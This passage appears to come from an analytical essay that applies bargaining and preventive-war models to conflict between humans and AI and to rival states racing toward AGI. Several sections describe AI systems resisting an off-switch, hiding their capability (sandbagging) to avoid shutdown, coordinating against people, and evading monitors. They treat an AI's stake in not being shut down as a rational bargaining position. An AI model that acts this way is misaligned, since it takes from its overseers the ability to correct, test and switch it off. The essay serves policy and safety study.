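If switching AI off today would destroy only 1 per cent of the disputed value, fighting now is worth 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94 of the whole flow. Suppose a war after the rise would still destroy 30 per cent. At a 5 per cent discount rate, people are certain to shut the AI down if its rise would take less than about 47 years, compared with 12.6 years in the previous case. At a 20 per cent discount rate, the limit rises from 3.2 years to about 12. In this example, an AI that people can easily switch off is in more danger from them than one they would have to fight.

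However, shutting AI down also means giving up whatever it would have produced. If people expect AI to cure diseases and make them rich, losing it might hurt them as much as a war would, and the limit is 12.6 years again. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, studies this loss with a two-period model. People can halt AI development after the first period and keep the current deal, or let it continue and accept whatever deal they can get when AI is stronger. They halt if the later deal would be worse for them than the current one, even when both sides could have gained from continuing. If the AI could commit in the first period to giving people a share in the second, they would never halt when both sides could gain from continuing.

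People may halt wastefully even if the AI cares about them to some degree. In Mohseni's numerical example, they do so in most cases if the AI does not care about them at all, and in even more cases if it cares moderately. This is because a moderately caring AI gives people a better deal at the start, so they have more to lose by continuing. The wasteful halting stops only when the AI's concern for people is nearly complete.

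If people will shut down any system that turns out to be very capable, every such system has a reason to seem weaker than it is. Mohseni finds that all highly capable systems hide their strength if hiding lowers their payoff by less than (1 − η)V, where η is the chance that tests detect the hiding and V is the value the system places on continuing. For example, if V is 10 and tests catch 60 per cent of attempts, systems hide whenever doing so lowers their payoff by less than 4. The result assumes that highly capable systems are not so common that people would halt without testing.

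In this situation, test results provide no information about strength. Hiding isn't a sign of bad intentions either, because an AI that cares about people may believe it can do more good by continuing. Researchers have made language models deliberately do badly on capability tests, but this doesn't show that any system has done so to avoid being shut down. Debs and Monteiro found that a high enough chance of detection deters a state from arming. Better detection also makes hiding less attractive in Mohseni's model, because it lowers (1 − η)V. Mohseni advises against rules that halt AI on the basis of capability alone.

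### The right to self-improve and the off-switch

The bargain itself may also change the balance of power, and Goldstein gives two examples of this between people and AI systems. An AI might want the right to improve itself, because greater ability would help with almost any goal. People might want a reliable off-switch, which the AI might resist because it cannot pursue its goals once it is off. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right would shift some power to the AI.

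Fearon's 1996 model fits this dispute well, though not Goldstein's argument about growth, because here the concession itself gives the AI more power. If small concessions change the odds only slightly, people could let an AI use a little more computing power for research on itself each year, and stop if it asked for enough to be worth fighting over. A limited power shift therefore does not rule out a compromise, but people may lose everything little by little, as Fearon's weaker state does.

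A small concession might still cause a large shift in power. If an AI needs only one more round of improvement to escape human control, permitting that round is like conceding the first foothold across a river in Fearon's model. People may not know in advance which round it will be. The chance of such a jump is a reason to make the steps small and to test the system between them.

An off-switch is harder to divide. If the AI's chance of winning is 0.05 when people have a working switch and 0.6 when they do not, the difference of 0.55 is larger than the jump of 0.43 at which patient sides are certain to fight when war destroys 30 per cent. No payment from the AI could then make up for people giving up the switch. Nor could any payment from people make up for an AI without a switch accepting one, since power would shift by the same amount in the other direction.

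As with the river, the size of the jump causes war only if one side is dissatisfied with the present arrangement. An AI that already has an off-switch can expect only 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 from fighting. Under current law, an AI system cannot own anything, so it receives even less than this if its goals differ from its owner's. In this example, people can keep the peace by leaving the switch alone and giving the AI a small stake in something else it values. But the stake should not be something that brings power, which rules out the computing power that an AI would probably want most.

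Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that both sides can gain from a long series of small trades. Attacking would then mean giving up all later trades, which raises the cost of war, d, in the bargaining model. But property would also make AI systems stronger. In the earlier example, AI's chance of winning rises from 0.05 to 0.9. Suppose these rights let it rise to 1. If trade does not change d, the limit at a 5 per cent discount rate goes up from 12.6 years to 14.7, so peace is harder to keep. If trade raises d from 0.3 to 0.4, the limit instead falls to 6.7 years.

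Salib and Goldstein think that where these rights make any difference, they are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. They expect that an AI without rights would attack very soon if it were neither easy to control nor overwhelmingly strong, so at worst rights would delay the conflict. They acknowledge that the delay could give the AI time to become unbeatable, so they propose recognising its property and contracts only as long as it does not use its resources to become more dangerous. Chadefaux's result also suggests that bargaining directly over the sources of power can prevent war, if people can check that the AI is keeping the deal.

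### What a peaceful path may still cost

A deal that avoids war may still be a bad one for the weaker side. When AI's chance of winning has reached 90 per cent and war would destroy 30 per cent of the prize, the AI will accept no less than 63 per cent of the prize, and people will accept as little as 7 per cent. Any peaceful deal therefore leaves people with between 7 and 37 per cent. They could still be better off than before if AI has made the prize much larger. If it is twenty times as large, even 7 per cent is more than everything they had at the start.

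Mohseni examines when this would happen by comparing people's share with what they had before AI. If AI makes resources four times as productive in people's hands, people need a quarter of all resources to be as well off as before. An AI that does not care about people will let them have resources only to keep up its own production, which partly depends on their work. If its output would fall by 40 per cent without them, both sides can gain from a deal that gives people between 25 and 40 per cent of resources. If its output would fall by only 10 per cent, no deal the AI would accept leaves people as well off as before.

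Even when a good deal exists, people may not get it. Bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if the talks failed. If a breakdown would leave them with half of their former welfare, an AI with enough bargaining power may be able to hold them to that half, unless it has to give them more to keep them working. They would accept such a deal and avoid war, but they would be worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

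In Mohseni's model, once an AI no longer needs people and they cannot harm it, they stay as well off as before only if its concern for them outweighs what it could do with their share of the resources. This requirement increases with the AI's capability. With the same fourfold productivity, an AI with all the bargaining power must put a weight of at least 0.87 on people's welfare if using all the resources would get it 10 units of its goal, and 0.99 if it would get 100. These figures depend on how the two payoffs are measured. The requirement approaches 1 only if the AI can always make good use of more resources, which Mohseni assumes but does not prove. An AI that wanted only a limited amount could meet the requirement much more easily.

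People may also value control for its own sake. Mohseni shows that they then need the AI to care somewhat about their welfare, even if its goals are limited, because an indifferent AI will take control away from them. The better their oversight works, the more the AI must care, since an AI that people rarely correct has little reason to resist their control. If people put equal weight on control and consumption, and the AI would otherwise achieve its goal completely, the weight it must put on their welfare rises from about 0.17 to 0.64 as the probability that they use full control to correct it rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

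### Can people bargain with AI at all?

Most of these arguments treat AI as a single opponent that weighs offers against the odds of war. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post that builds on Salib and Goldstein's article, notes that almost nobody has published formal models of conflict between people and AGI. The models by Saklakov and Mohseni are preprints from 2026. The assumption that AI can be a bargaining party has had too little scrutiny, and critics have several reasons to doubt it.

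Some AI systems may not respond to offers. A system could cause a disaster by pursuing a goal without considering what people might do in return, and people could not bargain with it. Clifton and colleagues describe another kind of system that understands offers but prefers conflict, either because it wants to harm the other side or because it would rather punish forever than accept second-best terms. They think such extremes are unlikely, though milder versions would narrow the bargaining range. They also suggest that training could produce such preferences if developers select the systems that do best relative to their opponents, because a system can then succeed by harming an opponent even if it also does somewhat worse itself.

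Goldstein also expects people who believe that AI can never be a real agent to put their own chance of victory at 1 and see no reason to negotiate. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) lists three conditions for stable cooperation that current AI development fails to meet. Even developers cannot read what their systems value, the systems have no reason to believe that people are looking after their interests, and the systems have no recourse against people who break a deal.

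The bargaining model can survive part of this criticism. Mohseni points out that it requires only that AI systems behave as if they had goals and that each side can affect how well the other does, so the systems don't have to be conscious or hold formal talks. People's reason to act early depends on how powerful they expect the AI to become, not on whether it can negotiate. But if an AI cannot respond to offers, there is no deal for its growing power to spoil, and people only have to decide whether they can control it.

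A second objection is that an overwhelmingly strong AI does not need to bargain. Goldstein excludes such systems, comparing them to people who step on anthills. Humans who are certain to lose a war can still hold out for as much as the war would destroy, but that gives them little to bargain with if it is only a hundredth of the prize. Mohseni notes that a fixed ability to do damage also counts for less as AI grows. Being able to destroy 10 units of output is a serious threat to an AI that produces 20, but not to one that produces 1,000.

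Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it had nothing to gain from people. Under the principle of comparative advantage, even an AI that is better than people at every task gains by leaving the less valuable tasks to them, because its time is worth more elsewhere. They admit that this argument fails if people use up something the AI is short of, such as energy. Mohseni adds that the value people add also has to be greater than the share they need to be as well off as before, which becomes less likely as AI depends on them less.

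Goldstein describes roughly human-level power as a "wide 'middle'" of the range of AI capabilities, but some critics think it will be very narrow. If it lasts only a few months, there may be little time for any bargaining, and people would have a stronger reason to act before it starts, since a rise that takes months is well inside the 12.6-year limit in the example. If power kept pace with capability and rose from 0.05 to 0.9 in Davidson's median of 2.9 years, war would be certain even at the 20 per cent discount rate. The critics are right that the bargaining would mostly have to take place before AI reached human-level power, when people might not yet take the danger seriously.

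The next difficulty is that AI consists of many systems, with different owners and perhaps different goals. Goldstein suggests that they could learn to act together in stages, first through strikes, then shared projects, then common defence. He adds that they could fight a civil war without forming a government, since most rebels fight without one. Salib and Goldstein argue that millions of copies of one model with identical goals might act as a single party if they could coordinate.

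AI systems may not unite, and Goldstein advises trying to prevent them from doing so. He suggests building systems that think in very different ways, so that they find it hard to coordinate. He borrows an example from Schelling, in which one man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob cannot agree on who goes first. If Goldstein is right, the chance that AI systems win a war depends on how well they cooperate, so it could rise quickly if they found a way to coordinate, even if no system became more capable.

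A divided AI side would also be harder to make deals with. In another part of Mohseni's analysis, the systems that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose well-behaved systems leave 30 per cent of resources to people and badly behaved ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the badly behaved systems and take away half of their resources, the expected penalty is 25 per cent. That is less than the 30 per cent they save by behaving badly, so the badly behaved systems gradually replace the others. People could then lose what a deal had given them even if every system that agreed to it kept its word.

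People also have conflicting interests. Salib and Goldstein observe that the company that shuts down an AI gets most of the benefit, while everyone else shares the risk that the AI will fight back. A company may therefore start a conflict that the rest of humanity would have avoided. Mohseni finds that people keep their bargaining power only if they control something the AI cannot get from anyone else. If several groups can supply the same thing, the AI can make them compete until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. A small group that controlled the supply of computing power could do well for a long time while most people became worse off.

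These divisions matter especially because people are building the AI whose power they have reason to fear. In Powell's models, the declining side cannot stop its rival from growing, but people acting together could stop making AI more capable. A company that stops alone can prevent only its own share of the growth.

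## 2025 and 2026: rival states and proposals to slow AI growth

Several writers have applied Powell's and Krainin's results to states racing to build advanced AI. If one state is about to pull far ahead, its rival may decide to act while it still can. Others reply that power would shift less, or more slowly, than this argument assumes, or that governments could slow the shift.

### The state that falls behind

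The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that AI takeoff could cause war by removing a state's reason to keep its agreements. A state usually keeps its word because it will deal with the others again, and they can punish it later. A state far enough ahead could prevent any punishment, so its rival could expect it to break its promises and see no better choice than to start a war first. The essay separates this from a second danger, in which a peaceful settlement exists but leaders miss it because they misread the situation or hold out for terms they wrongly think are fair. Powell's and Krainin's conditions cover only the first danger.

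In an example with invented numbers, states A and B both expect A's chance of winning a war to rise from 0.5 to 0.95 over three years as its AI improves. War would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and the discount rate is 5 per cent a year. For B, fighting now is worth 0.4 of the whole future flow of prizes, while waiting is worth at most 0.35, even if A hands over every prize for three years. Under Krainin's condition, war is certain if the rise takes less than about 4.7 years.

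The best-known statement of the argument is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume that the shift could be very large, very fast and easy to see. They think superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could give one state a "strategic monopoly", meaning complete control over its rivals. It might, for example, find all of a rival's nuclear submarines or stop all of its missiles. They distinguish this from a lesser dominance that leaves the rival's nuclear deterrent intact.

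They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. They expect that satellites could easily spot a government project to build superintelligence, and that spies could follow the work at most companies by exploiting one unknown flaw in an office messaging program or a phone.

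### Sabotage as a substitute for war

Hendrycks and colleagues expect B to threaten A's AI project with sabotage and A to hold back in response, so they do not conclude that war is inevitable. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. B would begin with spying, then secretly corrupt A's training runs, then openly attack the power or cooling of its data centres, and bomb the data centres only if all of this failed. A could not easily protect itself, since nobody can defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and one deep underground would take three to five times as long to build.

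The threat resembles the one in Debs and Monteiro's model, where a state does not arm because its rival would notice and attack. But sabotage destroys much less than war. Suppose sabotage would stop A's rise for good, destroy 4 per cent of the value and leave the two sides to split the rest evenly. B would then get 0.48 of the flow, compared with 0.4 from war. B would prefer sabotage to waiting whenever the rise takes less than about seven and a half years, which includes many rises it would not go to war over.

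Sabotage does little harm to either side, so B's threat to use it is believable, but A can also ignore the threat more easily. If A tries to pull ahead and B stops it, A gets 0.48, slightly less than the 0.5 it gets by holding back. If A succeeds, and gets half of each prize while it grows and only its war value afterwards, its payoffs over time are worth about 0.72. A therefore gains by trying if sabotage is more than 8 per cent likely to fail. If B could respond only with war, A would need a 31 per cent chance of avoiding it.

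*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which recommends deterrence and cooperation over racing, argues that such threats would probably slow AI progress but not stop it permanently. It adds that the standoff could become dangerous if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, because B could then threaten only missile strikes. In the example, B would be back to choosing between war and waiting. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr (2026) opposes great powers threatening to attack each other to enforce controls on AI, and would rely instead on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

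### Doubts about the size and speed of the shift

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon himself doubts that advanced AI would shift power this much between nuclear states. He argues that to escape nuclear retaliation, A would have to disarm B in one strike or block nearly everything B sent back. The strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at the same moment. Thousands of steps must go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. B can also add decoys, cut its control systems off from outside networks and choose its moves at random. Even if A had a perfect missile shield, B could smuggle bombs into A's cities.

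Fearon thinks that a nuclear state would remain very hard to conquer even if its enemy had superintelligence. He points to North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with that of the United States but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear states to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war may win.

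In the bargaining model, Fearon's argument means that d is high and A's power never comes close to 1. If war between evenly matched states would destroy at least a third of what is at stake, no rise in A's power, however large or fast, makes war certain. Hendrycks and colleagues' case for a strategic monopoly therefore depends on AI removing B's ability to retaliate.

Fearon's argument also depends on B having time to respond. He admits that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed for a while, and that the resulting arms race could be dangerous. He thinks that with conventional missile forces, too, a defender would need time to adapt or get similar AI. He expects new weapons to arrive more slowly than the ideas for them, because they require factories, budgets and training.

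In another chapter of the collection, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller assumes that AGI will not appear before the 2030s and will then take more than a few years to spread through armies and economies. He also assumes that outsiders will find progress hard to measure, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues describe a project that is easy to observe. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about the shift matter more for deterrence than its real pace. If B wrongly expects A's power to reach 0.95, it has the same reason to attack as if it were right. But Chinese leaders might not fear the shift, and might let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy it quickly and use it better.

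Mueller also draws on Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which covers attacks by states that want to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as by states that want to deny them to a rival. A state that already has AGI might therefore attack to keep others from catching up. In the bargaining model, the leader becomes the declining side once its rivals start to close the gap.

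The contributors to the collection also disagree about whether speed is dangerous. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the main danger is a long period of doubt before AGI arrives, because states may misjudge each other. A faster, more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks the pace itself is harmful because it leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety. Kreps is concerned with private information rather than commitment. Under Krainin's condition, a longer shift gives A more time to compensate B, but if Kreps is right, it also gives both states more time to make mistakes.

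### Promises of restraint

B has a reason to attack because A cannot credibly promise to be restrained later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examined how the United States might make such a promise believable if it were the first to build powerful AI. The promise is limited to not using a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling" it.

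In their model, A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A can pay some cost to signal restraint, and B then decides whether to attack. If B waits, A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. They compare four kinds of cost:

| Kind of cost | When A pays it | Example | Would it stop an aggressive A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake | Only if the cost is at least as large as the gain from dominance |
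| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back if it keeps its promise | Assets that a third party holds | Only if the cost is at least as large as the gain from dominance |

Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive state would accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would. Suppose dominance is worth 10 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained A, and each side would lose 3 in a preventive war. An aggressive A would accept a sunk cost of up to 13 to avoid the war and keep its chance of dominance, while a restrained A would accept at most 3 to avoid the war.

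A pledge does work if breaking it lowers A's payoff by at least 10, because an aggressive A then does better to keep it. B still cannot tell which kind of state it faces, but either kind would keep the pledge. However, Patell and Guest doubt that a damaged reputation would lower A's payoff by nearly that much. American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state would have little need for other countries' goodwill.

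They also allow for a restrained government becoming aggressive later. If B would lose 10 by being trampled and 3 by going to war, it waits only if the chance of that change is at most 30 per cent. This calculation matters when the loss from breaking the promise is too small to restrain an aggressive state. If the loss is large enough, a change of government makes no difference unless the new leaders value dominance even more than the model assumed.

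Most of the practical measures Patell and Guest examine are modest. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI models should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, or give Congress more say over first strikes. They think that no single measure would be enough, but that several together might be.

Three other devices are more speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise, while still using them remotely. It could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Or it could set some of its own military systems to shut down if it struck first. All three would be hard to verify, because a rival would have to trust the systems it knew about and be sure that the United States had no secret ones. If an AI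 system had built-in limits, the rival would also need to know that the system would not help build a successor without those limits.

Patell and Guest conclude that a believable promise is hard to make if rivals are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. If rivals have doubts, even a partial assurance may be enough. Doubt about how far A will rise also weakens B's reason to attack in Krainin's model.

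### What an extra year or two would buy

A could also agree to gain power more slowly, or to gain less of it. Chadefaux studied such bargains over the shift itself, and Goldstein's proposal to limit growth in AI capability would be another. Other proposals followed in 2026. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September.

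According to the news agency ANI's report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. People who want to slow AI mostly have reasons other than preventing war between states, such as gaining time for safety research. A delay may be worthwhile for those reasons even if it has no effect on the balance of power.

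In the example, A's rise takes three years, and war is certain if it takes less than 4.7. If a slowdown adds one year, war is still certain. If it adds two, a peaceful deal is just possible. How much this matters depends on how destructive the war would be:

| Share of the value that war destroys | War certain if the rise takes less than | Rise over three years | Rise over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
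| 0.1 | 8.8 years | war certain | war certain |
| 0.2 | 4.7 years | war certain | peace possible |
| 0.25 | 2.6 years | peace possible | peace possible |
| 0.32 or more | never certain | peace possible | peace possible |

The two extra years change the result only in the second row. Even in that row, peace is possible only if A gives up nearly everything while it grows. If A sets all the terms, B will fight if A's rise is steady and takes less than 12 years.

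The extra time also has to lengthen the rise itself. If A pauses for two years and then rises over the three years it would have taken anyway, the condition for war does not hold on the first day. It holds about three months later, when the end of the rise is 4.7 years away, and B attacks during the pause because it knows the rise will follow. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* similarly argues that a lasting slowdown would help but that a temporary pause could make the period after it more explosive. If A catches up after the pause by completing its rise in two years, the whole process takes four years and war is certain from the start.

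In the example, a cap that kept A's chance of winning at or below 0.75 would also stop war from being certain. B could achieve some of this by improving its defences, without slowing A's AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prepare in this way, by making its AI industry more resilient and finding ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled forces, whatever the pace of AI progress.

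A pause can also help if the two sides use it to make later promises enforceable. Suppose A's rise still takes three years, but an agreement could stop A from using its new strength for another year and nine months. That would do as much for peace as stretching the rise to 4.7 years. It could also keep the two-year pause from failing after three months, if the agreement were ready in time and B expected it to be.

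Governments had taken only small steps towards such an agreement by early October 2026. In September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. These could make leaders less likely to misread each other. A few days later, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Neither step limits how far or how fast power can shift.

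### Keeping to a cap

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to AI development because armed forces want the same dangerous capabilities that would trigger the halt, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They still hope the standoff will end in slow AI self-improvement under joint supervision. In their plan, each side uses the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and the inspections make a slower pace possible.

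Inspecting AI is harder than inspecting nuclear plants. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so alike that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to be recognisable, for example by using separate hardware. This would make some kinds of arming easier to detect, but civilian AI that speeds up research and industry could still shift power. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI systems could one day inspect a site and report only whether it complies.

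Amodei's embedded evaluators could reveal progress that companies keep secret, but they would reassure a rival state only if it trusted them. The larger the possible shift in power, the better the monitoring has to be, as in the earlier example of arming in secret.

A cap can also favour one side, depending on when it takes effect and what it limits. If it freezes AI when A already has a 0.7 chance of winning, B's war value stays at 0.24 of the flow instead of 0.4, and B loses any chance of catching up. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on both the ability of its AI systems and the number of chips it has to run them, so a limit on ability alone would favour the state with more chips, while a limit on chips would favour the state with better software.

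The leading state may see no reason to agree to a cap. In the example, A gets 0.5 of the flow if a cap keeps the two sides even, 0.4 if B attacks and about 0.72 if B lets A rise. A therefore prefers the cap only if it thinks B is more than 69 per cent likely to attack. If A believes Fearon's argument that nuclear weapons make such an attack very unattractive, it will probably refuse.

Shared dangers make agreement easier. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race and finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse or misaligned AI, could create conditions for cooperation. Suppose an uncapped race in which B does not attack has a 15 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves A with nothing, and the cap removes this risk. A would then accept the cap if it thought B was more than 54 per cent likely to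 attack. With a chance of catastrophe above 31 per cent, A would accept the cap even if it were sure B would never attack.
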